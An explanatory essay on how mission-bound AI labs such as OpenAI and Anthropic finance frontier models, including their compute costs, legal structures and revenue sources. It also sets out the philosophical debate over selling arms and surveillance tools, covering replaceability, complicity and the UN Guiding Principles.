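# How a Mission-Bound AI Lab Can Fund Itself, and the Ethics of Military and Surveillance Sales

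## Why a mission-bound AI lab needs revenue

A mission-bound AI lab is an AI developer whose charter or controlling body commits it to a public purpose beyond profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. The company's legal form includes a public purpose, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quoted as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Both labs sell to consumers, businesses and governments, including armed forces. Whether they should take that money is a moral question, but they seek so much money overall largely to cover their costs.

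### What a frontier model costs

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. It consists largely of parameters, which are numerical settings, and training is the search for good values for them. The computer reads a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and shifts the parameters slightly so as to shrink the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Engineers commonly estimate the work at six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token:

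operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens (both invented round numbers). The formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. One specialised chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,500 years, so a lab runs tens of thousands of chips at once. With 50,000 chips, training would take ten weeks and cost about $170 million at $2 per chip per hour.

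That sum pays for one successful run. Researchers also run many trials to settle the design and train the finished model further on practice tasks. Once people start using the model, every answer takes more computation, so free users add to the cost without adding to the income. Rivals catch up within months, and the next model usually needs more chips, which the lab has to reserve years ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus Anthropic filed before its planned public share sale, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion.

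Donations fall far short of an AI lab's costs. In *The Pitfalls of Profits* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2004), the Northwestern University economist Burton Weisbrod reported that charitable giving in the United States had stayed at about 1.8 to 2 percent of donors' income for many years. The figure is old, but if giving still grows only as fast as incomes, it can't keep up with a lab whose costs multiply every few years. The lab would also compete with hospitals and food banks for the same gifts. The YMCA, the largest American nonprofit by earned income in 2001, had revenues of $4.1 billion. Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's count, has raised $141 billion, which it could do because investors expect a profit. A few people are rich enough to fund a lab alone for a year or two, but the lab would then depend on pleasing a single donor.

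### Legal forms, and who can enforce the mission

A nonprofit can charge fees, pay salaries, own companies and earn a surplus, but it cannot distribute that surplus to owners. It cannot sell shares in itself, because a share is a claim on distributed profit. This is a severe handicap for an organisation that must spend billions before its first sale.

The board of a nonprofit decides what the mission requires. The main outside enforcer is the state attorney general, who oversees charitable assets on the public's behalf and can take directors to court for misusing them, which ordinary citizens usually cannot do. The federal tax authority can also withdraw a nonprofit's tax exemption. Weisbrod described how St. David's, a nonprofit hospital system in Texas, formed a partnership with a for-profit chain in 1996. The tax authority ruled that St. David's had not kept clear control and withdrew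 its exemption. A jury restored it after a long legal fight that used up money meant for local charities.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than profit. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. The company must report to its stockholders on its progress at least every two years. It doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its own rules require it.

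Very few people can hold the directors to this duty. The directors do not owe it to the people the mission is meant to help. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and only if they have what Delaware Lawyer (2022) called sufficient "skin in the game." Together, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private lab worth $1 trillion, plaintiffs would need $20 billion of stock between them. If the lab were listed, they would need $2 million.

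Those who clear the bar then face strong protection for directors. A decision satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not in itself make a director an interested party. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes how a Delaware court applied these rules on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted financing that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, and other stockholders sued. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the highest price they can reasonably get. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty and dismissed the claims.

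An AI lab's directors have good protection against stockholders who wanted the money if they turn down a lucrative military contract for the sake of the mission, and the same protection against stockholders who cared about the mission if they sign it. The MPower plaintiffs challenged only the financial side, not the committee's weighing of the public benefit, so it remains uncertain how a court would treat a suit about the mission itself.

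Both labs have added another body above the company. OpenAI's public benefit corporation sits under a nonprofit foundation, which keeps the attorneys general involved. An earlier arrangement, from 2019, capped what investors could earn. Anthropic, listed as "Anthropic, PBC" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose directors. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it will run the company only after enough of the founders have left.

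### Who pays, and what they can ask for

A lab can draw on eight broad sources of money. In the table, an API is a connection through which a customer's software uses a model, and the lab charges for the amount of text the model processes.

| Avenue | Who pays | What the payer gets | Pressure the payer can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts and grants | Rich individuals, foundations, public research funders | No product; sometimes research on a chosen subject | Conditions on use; withholding the next gift |
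| Equity and debt | Investment funds, technology companies, banks, the public after listing | Shares, or repayment with interest | Votes, board seats, loan terms, refusing the next round |
| Licences | Usually a large technology company | The right to build the model into its own products | Demands for exclusivity; hard bargaining at renewal |
| API access | Software developers and businesses | A model inside their own software | Switching to a rival |
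| Subscriptions and enterprise contracts | Individuals and employers | Access for a regular fee | Cancelling; large firms can negotiate terms |
| Advertising | Advertisers | Users' attention | Moving their budgets; a steady pull towards longer use and more data on users |
| Civil government work | Ministries, agencies, public services | Tools for staff and for the public | Procurement rules, budget cuts, regulation |
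| Defence and intelligence work | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Models for military and secret work, sometimes in special versions | Terms on permitted use; cancellation; exclusion from other government business |

Revenue is what customers pay for a product, so it doesn't include equity or debt. Investors buy a claim on profits the lab has yet to make, and lenders must be repaid with interest. Raising $10 billion therefore delays the lab's need for sales but also increases it.

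Amazon both invests in Anthropic and rents it computing capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traces Amazon's investment through Amazon's financial reports. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes are now converting into nonvoting stock. Amazon has also provided a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers computing capacity, and it holds an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. Nonvoting stock gives Amazon no formal say in Anthropic's decisions, but Amazon can still influence them because it supplies both chips and credit.

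### Why the source of income matters

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out the standard theory of nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). It starts with purchases that the buyer cannot check. Someone who pays for famine relief abroad never sees whether the food arrived, so a profit-seeking firm could deliver less and keep the difference. Hansmann called this contract failure. A ban on distributing profit weakens the temptation to cheat because no owner can pocket the savings, though it does not rule out waste or high salaries. Hansmann also distinguished nonprofits funded by donations from those funded by fees, whose customers can often judge what they are getting.

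A business that pays for API access can test the model, but it is much harder to test whether a lab is keeping its promise to benefit humanity, because outsiders rarely see which projects it dropped or how carefully it handled a dangerous capability. By Hansmann's reasoning, a ban on distributing profit would do the most good in this situation, but a public benefit corporation has no such ban. Its directors must instead balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit, and hardly anyone can enforce that duty.

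Some legal scholars reply that an enterprise without shareholders to answer to will grow slack. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) disputes this and reports prolonged economic success among nonprofit businesses. It mentions AAA, the American motoring association, which has more than 59 million members. But a motoring club does not have to raise tens of billions of dollars before it can sell anything, so AAA's success is weak evidence that a frontier lab could do without investors.

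Weisbrod asked what happens to a nonprofit once it starts to sell, on the premise that an organisation's sources of money partly determine its behaviour. The danger is usually called mission drift, a gradual change of aims to suit whoever pays. The example closest to a research lab is the $25 million contract that the University of California, Berkeley, signed with the drug company Novartis in 1998. In return for its money, Novartis got the first right to bid on the plant biology department's discoveries, including some that federal money had paid for, and seats on the committee that reviewed the department's research. Scholars from Michigan State University studied the deal for two years and found no evidence that it had tainted the research. They still advised universities to avoid such contracts, because this one had set colleagues against each other and created a possible conflict of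 interest in the tenure review of a professor who had criticised it.

Drift can also come through managers' pay. Weisbrod and his colleagues found that nonprofit hospitals facing more competition shifted their chief executives' pay from fixed salaries towards bonuses, which usually depend on financial results. He left it to further research to determine whether this harmed patients or the public.

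The broader statistics are suggestive at best. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Social Enterprises Linked to Poor Performance in Nonprofits* reports Rebecca Tekula's study of tax forms from 700 social service organisations in New York from 2000 to 2005. As income from side businesses rose, the share of each donated dollar that reached services fell. Tekula attributed this to profits going back into the business while losses came out of money meant for clients. Badly run charities may also be more likely to try side businesses. Not everyone in the field shared Weisbrod's worry. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Weisbrod Redux*, T.J. Zak, who ran an organisation promoting social enterprise in Pittsburgh, strongly defended commercial activity where it is appropriate.

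An AI lab differs from most of these cases because it sells the same technology that its mission concerns. A side business is therefore unlikely to distract it from its models. Mission drift would instead appear in which abilities it builds, whom it builds them for, and which limits on use it gives up.

### Mozilla and its largest customer

The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns several companies, including the one that makes the Firefox web browser. Google pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla reported $658.5 million of Firefox-related income for 2024 and expects to spend about $650 million in 2026, so the browser brings in roughly what the whole group spends.

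A US judge ruled in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 the same judge barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for six years but let it keep paying for default status. The competition authorities have appealed against that concession, and the American Antitrust Institute has asked for a ban on such payments in a brief, according to its *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google’s Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026). Mozilla opposes a ban, and has told the appeals court that without the money it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", as quoted in MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). Mozilla could sell default status to Microsoft's Bing instead, but its own research suggests that revenue would fall sharply, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter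 antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026).

Mozilla describes itself as "born to challenge a tech monopoly", yet it is now asking a court to let Google, a monopolist, keep paying it. Mozilla has an interest in making the loss of that money sound serious, and with about $1.4 billion in reserve, roughly two years' spending, it would not close immediately. It takes no side in the rest of the case, and Google may not have asked for its help. Mozilla also lists more varied revenue among its goals.

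### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about a lab's sales to armies or police often fail to separate three questions: whether the sale is wrong in itself, whether the money corrupts the lab, and whether the lab needs the money.

Whether a sale is wrong in itself depends on what the customer will do with the product and how much of the blame the seller shares, and hardly at all on the price. A lab that gave a secret police force a tool for tracking dissidents would do much the same wrong as one that sold it.

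A sale can corrupt the seller even when the product harms nobody. In 1997 the American Medical Association agreed to endorse heating pads and humidifiers made by the appliance company Sunbeam. Ethicists objected to doctors endorsing goods for money, more than 2,700 members resigned, and the association paid over $10 million to settle with Sunbeam after the deal collapsed. Similarly, a contract to summarise maintenance manuals for an air force may hurt nobody but leave a lab with a sales team and a budget that depend on the next contract, which may be for targeting.

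A lab may excuse a sale by saying it needs the money. This excuse is strongest when the risk of corruption is highest, because both grow with the customer's share of the lab's income. A lab that gets 1 percent of its income from a customer can refuse that customer with little effect. If the share is half, the lab might not survive refusing, but the customer can also dictate much of what the lab does.

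The need for revenue also rests on an earlier choice to build the most capable models. A group that only studied other developers' models could operate on far smaller sums, perhaps on grants alone. OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that they must build the most capable models themselves to influence how the technology turns out. Anyone who rejects that premise will not accept need as a defence of any sale. Those who accept it still have to ask whether the mission depends on the particular contract in question. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. Its computing commitments are about six times that, but it would still be hard to argue that its survival depends on any one customer.

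## Arguments about selling arms and surveillance tools before AI labs existed

Sellers who say they need the money often add that the customer would otherwise buy the same thing elsewhere. British ministers used this argument to defend arms sales to apartheid South Africa. Two British philosophers examined it closely in the 1970s, and much of the later debate goes back to their disagreement about a hypothetical chemist.

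### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who would push the research harder. He admits that the other man's zeal is partly why he wants George to take the job.

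Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. On that view George should clearly take the post, because his family gains and the weapons research slows a little. Williams thought this answer was wrong, but he objected even more to how utilitarians reach it. They hold people as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams called negative responsibility. The more zealous the rival candidate is, then, the stronger George's duty to work on weapons he abhors. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, because George would have to treat a conviction he has built his life around as one satisfaction among many, and drop it whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would produce more well-being.

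Williams argued that a consistent utilitarian should give little or no weight to the guilt that would make George miserable in the laboratory. Guilt would make sense only if George had done wrong, and by utilitarian standards he wouldn't have. Nor could a utilitarian object that George would set a bad example, since he is too obscure for anyone to follow. That objection has more force for a government or a large manufacturer, because they are well known.

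Williams accepted that integrity can give way when enough lives depend on it, but he offered no rule for how many. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that Jim probably should, and objected only to treating this as obvious. His argument about integrity concerns a person whose life is built around a conviction. A company has no such life, although the people who work there do, so the argument fits an engineer deciding whether to join a weapons project better than it fits the firm deciding whether to bid.

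### Glover's reply

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover defended judging acts by their consequences. He admitted that this made the older chemist's argument hard to answer. He also saw that the argument would excuse working as a hired killer or as a torturer for the South African police, since someone else is always willing to do the job.

Glover first addressed the argument that one person's part is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village at lunchtime, each taking a bowl of a hundred beans from a different one of the hundred unarmed villagers. A week later the bandits have qualms, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has perceptibly harmed anyone, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of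 degree, each contributor is responsible for a share of the total, in this case one lunch, which he called the principle of divisibility.

Later work has asked whether a small contribution also counts when harm increases only at certain thresholds. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) imagines a butcher who orders chickens 25 at a time. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds, so the expected effect of each purchase is one chicken. Mark Budolfson replied in 2019 that real supply chains contain waste and spare stock, which absorb small changes, so the expected effect of one purchase may be far below the average effect. This objection is weaker for arms sales, because a ministry would notice if a consignment of rifles didn't arrive.

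These points don't answer the argument that "someone else will do it". If George refuses the job and his rival accepts it, the harm is the same. Glover thought that asking what would happen if everyone did the same didn't help either, because a fair description of George's act has to include the fact that another chemist would take his place. With that fact included, the question usually has the same answer as asking about the effects of George's act alone.

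Glover looked instead at side effects. A chemist who turns the job down may find more useful research, which the other candidates might not have bothered to look for. Refusing on principle also lowers the standing of weapons work a little among colleagues, and leaves the chemist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A chemist who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive his employer for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some side effects, which Glover called spirals, reinforce themselves, as when each person who sells a falling currency frightens others into selling. But he conceded that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing, and that an obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

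Many people would say that George must refuse, whatever the consequences. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover's main objection was that other people are likely to suffer when someone refuses in order to avoid doing wrong himself. He added that a person can overrule a strong moral feeling without losing his integrity. His example was an atheist, brought up to go to church, who may rightly ignore the guilt he feels about staying in bed on a Sunday morning. Glover also thought that we confuse judging acts with judging people, and that we can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot while still thinking he should have.

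The atheist is a poor comparison because he has given up the belief that made his guilt appropriate, while George still thinks on reflection that chemical weapons are wrong. Glover's complaint about who bears the harm is harder to dismiss. If the rival really would develop a deadlier weapon, its victims gain nothing from George's integrity.

### The replaceability sum

In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. The British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought it from the United States. The political philosopher James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, uses this as his example of what he calls the inconsequence argument. It is also known as the replaceability argument: a sale does little or no harm if another seller would have made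 it anyway. As a sum:

net harm of selling = harm done with one's own product − (chance that a rival supplies it × harm done with the rival's product)

Suppose a firm is considering selling rubber-bullet launchers to an interior ministry that will use them on protesters. It expects them to cause 100 serious injuries over the life of the contract. If it refuses, there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will supply less accurate launchers, which would cause 120 serious injuries. The net harm of the sale is 100 − (0.8 × 120), or 4 injuries. If the chance is 90 percent, the result is −8, and the firm can present the sale as reducing injuries. The break-even point is about 83 percent. These figures are invented, and a real seller's would be mostly guesswork, so whether the sale looks harmful or humane can depend on a difference of a few percentage points that nobody can measure.

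Christensen argues that a seller can estimate the chance that a buyer would get the same goods elsewhere only by knowing whether other suppliers have the right product in the right quantity at the right time, at a comparable price, and whether their governments will go on licensing it. He also points out that buyers normally pick a supplier for a reason, such as better quality or a lower price. It is therefore sensible to assume that the sale will make a difference unless the seller has evidence beforehand that it won't. The British government could hardly have had such evidence in 2015, when it licensed a firm to sell tear gas and other crowd-control equipment to Hong Kong, because it set no limit on the quantity.

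Competition can also increase the harm, because an additional bidder usually lowers the price, so the ministry can buy more. If the firm's offer lets the ministry buy a tenth more launchers, injuries from the firm's launchers rise from 100 to 110 and the net harm rises from 4 to 14. Even a losing bid can do damage if the winner had to lower its price to match.

Rivals may also react to a refusal. If a public refusal embarrassed some of them into staying out and cut the chance of replacement from 80 to 60 percent, the net harm of selling would be 28 injuries. But a refusal could backfire, since a rival that wins the contract has more money to develop its next product. The formula should therefore use the chance of replacement after the refusal has had its effect, which depends on how visible and respected the refuser is.

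The calculation has a deeper problem when several sellers use it at once. If five identical manufacturers are each certain that one of the others would step in, each calculates that its own sale does no net harm. If a hundred people are then injured, the calculation attributes none of the injuries to any manufacturer. A seller can use it to work out what its own refusal would change, but it is a poor guide to who is responsible for the result.

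Christensen adds a kind of harm to which replaceability doesn't apply. Offering weapons to a government that brutalises its people conveys to the victims that their interests count for little, and if they take it that way, the insult leaves them worse off. Only one seller wins a given contract, but many can make offers, and each offer adds an insult. He cites the London arms fair, to which the British government has invited Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. The argument works even for people who care only about outcomes. But an insult is a small harm compared with serious physical injury, and Christensen accepts that the argument does not settle the matter by itself. His points about price and evidence are stronger objections to Hammond's defence.

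### Complicity

Complicity is moral responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice has to make a difference to the outcome, and the replaceability argument depends heavily on the answer.

Christopher Kutz argued in his book *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it even if their contribution makes no difference. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) quotes his principle, which holds them accountable "independently of the actual difference" they make. Kutz based this accountability on a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. One of his cases is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some go into land mines for export.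 The engineer may dislike the company's aims, but Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with it. Another case is Miriam, who has pacifist leanings and works in a university laboratory on a defence-funded technology that is likely to end up in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replied that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't coherently intend one without the other.

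Pauer-Studer agrees with the verdict on Miriam but not with the reasoning. She objects that some people rationalise well enough to feel no tension, so they would escape criticism under a theory that relies on psychological coherence. She asks instead whether someone's description of their job fits the rules and purposes of the institution. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS's own courts who prosecuted camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings. He could think of himself as upholding the law only by accepting the standards of an organisation that was committing mass murder under orders.

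Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argued against Kutz that nobody is implicated in a wrong without some causal influence on it. Principals and accomplices both have such influence, but an accomplice has it through the principal. On this view, a seller can still be implicated even if another seller could have taken their place. If a killer uses a dealer's pistol, the dealer has contributed to the death even if the shop next door had the same pistol for sale. The replaceability argument concerns only whether the outcome would have been different without the dealer, which is a separate question from whether the dealer contributed to it.

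Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin also require a causal link, or at least a potential one. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their 2013 book, they separate accomplices from people who carry out a wrong together, who each bear full responsibility for it, and from those who merely overlook or pardon it without affecting it. They grade an accomplice's blame with a formula, which *What is complicity?*, an outline of the book, sets out:

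blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew that the act would contribute to the result, and knew that the result would be wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but scores zero on responsibility, so he bears no blame. Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Contribution covers how essential the help was, how close it was to the harm in the causal chain, and whether it could be undone. Shared purpose is how far the accomplice wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

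An arms dealer who would be just as happy if the guns rusted in a warehouse does not share the buyer's purpose, so the second half of the formula is zero. The first half is still above zero if the dealer knew what the buyer was likely to do, so "We only sell the equipment" is at most a partial defence. Replaceability is considered as part of contribution. Help is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in only some of the ways events might have gone. A ready substitute lowers the score, but not to zero.

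No one can measure badness or shared purpose on a common scale, so the formula works better as a checklist than as arithmetic. A reviewer in *Ethics & International Affairs* called the book's framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people in a real predicament. Lepora and Goodin had in mind aid agencies, which may be able to feed starving people only by letting a warlord take some of the food. They hold that such a contribution can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, but that it remains wrong in itself, even when the agency's intentions are good. An agency that admits the wrong has a reason to keep looking for a way to stop feeding the warlord.

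### Arming a just defender

Unlike the buyers discussed so far, many buyers of weapons have no wrongful purpose, and Christensen, in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, defends the arms trade by appealing to their needs. Everyone has a right not to be killed, tortured or assaulted, and governments have a duty to protect their people from these attacks, which in any realistic world requires weapons. Countries that can't make adequate weapons have to import them, and a ban on the trade would leave their people exposed to neighbours with arms factories. Countries that could make their own may still reasonably buy abroad if others make weapons more cheaply. If it is right for these countries to buy weapons, it must be right for someone to sell to them.

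The argument not only permits sales but can also count against refusing them. When a country is fighting off an invasion and few suppliers can meet its needs, refusing to sell also harms people. The replaceability calculation omits this harm because it counts only the harm done with a product, not the harm it prevents. A seller who claims credit because protesters would otherwise have faced a worse launcher has to apply the same reasoning when its refusal to sell leaves a town undefended.

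The right to security also limits what may be sold, and to whom. Christensen rules out weapons that pose an excessive threat to people who are not legitimate targets, such as nerve gas, which drifts, and land mines, which go on killing long after a war. He also rules out sales to governments that attack their own citizens or wage unjust wars. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, has a narrower ban. Its members may not authorise exports that they know would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, so the ban does not necessarily cover sales to a government that tortures many people.

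Governments that arm oppressive regimes usually say the sales make their own citizens safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States increased arms sales to several governments whose abuses its own State Department had criticised, because they were helping it fight terrorism. One was Uzbekistan. The department reported in 2006 that torture there was systematic. Christensen asks for evidence that such sales reduce terrorism, since arming a hated government may help its enemies recruit. He also questions whether citizens have a right to the extra safety, because a right to security is a right to adequate protection rather than maximum protection. Finally, he asks whether the exporting country could gain the same safety in some other way.

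Christensen's main objection would hold even if the sales worked and no alternative did. A mother may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her dying child, even though she would do no more harm than she prevents. Similarly, a government's duty to protect its citizens covers only permissible means, and he doesn't think equipping torturers is one of them. The analogy is strongest for equipment that security forces use directly on prisoners or demonstrators. It is weaker for an air-defence radar, which is little use against dissidents but may still help the regime survive.

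Christensen (2019), in *Arming the Outlaws*, considers the more awkward case of a vicious government with a real enemy. He starts from a presumption against arming such states and asks whether their need to defend themselves, which their citizens may share, can override it. The United States and Britain faced this choice in 1941, when they began shipping tanks and aircraft to Stalin's Soviet Union. The weapons helped defeat Nazi Germany and, in doing so, did a great deal to keep Stalin in power. Few people now think the shipments were a mistake, which suggests that the presumption can be overridden, though Nazi Germany was about as dangerous an enemy as any country has faced.

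Another defence is that it is better for liberal democracies to make these sales than for Russia or China to, because the democracies might use their influence for good and their rivals would lose income. Christensen answers that there are more suitable rewards for good behaviour than the tools of repression, and that a seller gives up any chance of persuading others not to sell. He concedes that competing on price reduces what other oppressive exporters earn.

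### After delivery

Weapons last for decades, so a buyer who seems acceptable at the time of the sale may later misuse them. Christensen gives the example of a rebel movement with a just cause. A country that supports the rebels with troops or air cover can withdraw them as soon as the rebels start killing civilians, but it can't take back rifles it has supplied. The ammunition will run out, but the rebels may find more. Rebels often do become more abusive, because when a government punishes people for joining a revolt, the revolt's leaders come under pressure to punish people for staying out.

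Weapons sold to a friendly government can also pass to a hostile successor. Before the 1979 revolution, the United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the Shah's Iran, then a close ally. The Islamic Republic inherited them and flew them against Iraq in the 1980s. The United States stopped supplying spare parts, which grounded many of the aircraft, but far from all.

The F-14 case also shows that a seller's control is a matter of degree. A buyer who depends on the seller for parts, ammunition, training or software updates risks losing them if it breaks its promises. Many exporters also require buyers to certify who will use the goods, and forbid resale without permission. These measures work best against theft and diversion, and much less well when the buyer's government changes. Enforcing them also takes political will, because a seller who cuts off an important customer loses income and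 often an ally. Sellers should therefore consider what a future government might do with the goods, as well as what the current one promises.

### What is different about surveillance

Equipment for intercepting messages or tracking phones can lead to injury, though it injures nobody directly. In 2021 French investigating judges charged executives of the firm Amesys with complicity in torture over the sale of an internet-monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. When surveillance contributes to a crime such as torture, the theories of complicity apply as they do to guns. Critics also object to surveillance even when nobody is arrested.

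The oldest objection to surveillance is that it invades privacy. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, in *The Right to Privacy* (1890), defended a right "to be let alone". Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) gave a more usable test, which is whether information is passed on in line with the expectations of the setting where people shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has not agreed to tell an employer or the police. This test explains why collecting facts that are each fairly public can still be an intrusion. Neighbours may each see someone leave the house, but a complete record of that person's movements over a year can reveal an affair, an illness or a religion that none of them knew about.

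Surveillance may also chill speech, meaning that people avoid lawful reading, writing or meeting because someone might be watching. This is hard to prove because it consists of things that don't happen. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed mass collection of internet data. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after these disclosures, from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

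Monthly views of the Wikipedia articles had been rising and were at about 3.0 million just before the disclosures. Within two months they had fallen by roughly a quarter, to about 2.2 million, and the upward trend had turned into a decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable break, so a general loss of interest in Wikipedia is unlikely to explain the drop.

Penney's page-view data don't show who stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism shortly beforehand, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Penney also measured the reaction to news about surveillance, rather than to the surveillance itself, which had gone unnoticed for years. A programme that stays secret may have no chilling effect, but that does little to justify it. The study is still good evidence that some people avoid legal reading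 when they think the state may be watching.

Another objection to surveillance applies even if the watcher never misuses it. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. By this definition, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness could end at any time. The historian Quentin Skinner has applied the idea to surveillance, arguing that people lose freedom when someone can read their messages at will, whether or not anyone does. On this view, a police force with a clean record can still wrong people by holding this power.

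Taken without limits, the objection would condemn every police force, since any of them could abuse its powers. Pettit answers that power stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it can effectively control and contest it. By that standard, a wiretap on one suspect may be acceptable if an independent judge approves it and it can be challenged at trial, but bulk collection under secret rules is not. A seller who applies this standard has to consider the buyer's courts, press and legislature as well as its record, and ask whether they could stop an abuse.

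There is also a case for selling surveillance tools, because police use intercepted calls to find kidnappers and break up terrorist plots, and people have a right to security against both. This supports targeted tools more strongly than bulk ones, but the same equipment can often do both kinds of surveillance. Victims of misuse may also never find out, because copying a message, unlike shooting someone, leaves no visible sign.

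### What firms owe under the UN Guiding Principles

Most philosophical work on arms sales concerns what governments may sell or license. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, also cover companies. Under the principles, firms of all sizes should respect human rights, even where local law requires less or the authorities don't enforce the law. A company therefore can't fully answer criticism of a sale by pointing to its export licence.

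Under the principles, a firm may cause harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it through its products or a business partner without contributing. A firm that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help repair the damage. One that is only linked to harm should use its influence to prevent or reduce it. If the firm has too little influence, it should seek more, and if that fails, consider ending the relationship after weighing whether leaving would itself hurt people.

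Under the principles, a firm has to carry out human rights due diligence. It should assess how its business is likely to affect people's rights, including by consulting those who might be harmed, then act on the findings, check whether the action worked, and report on it publicly. Due diligence has to continue for as long as the business relationship does, which partly answers the objection about control after delivery. The principles don't excuse a sale on the grounds that a competitor would have made it.

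The principles are weak on enforcement because they create no new legal obligations and no court or inspector applies them directly. The line between contributing to harm and merely being linked to it is also unclear, and a firm has every reason to claim it was only linked to the harm, because then it isn't expected to repair it. Secrecy makes this worse in defence and policing, where a firm often can't tell the public what it sold, let alone consult the people its customer is watching.

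### Tainted money

Another defence of a doubtful sale is that the proceeds will do good. The classic dispute over this defence concerned a gift. In 1905 a Congregational missionary board in the United States accepted $100,000 from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. Washington Gladden, a leading Congregational minister, protested that Rockefeller had made his fortune by crushing competitors unfairly, and that a church that took the money could no longer criticise how he got it. It then emerged that the board had asked for the gift, and the board kept the money.

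George Bernard Shaw presented the opposing view the same year in his play *Major Barbara*, in which a Salvation Army officer resigns when the Army takes money from a whisky distiller and from her father, who makes weapons. In the preface, Shaw sides with the Army. He argues that nearly all money in an unjust society is tainted, and that refusing it feeds nobody and leaves it with the people least fit to have it.

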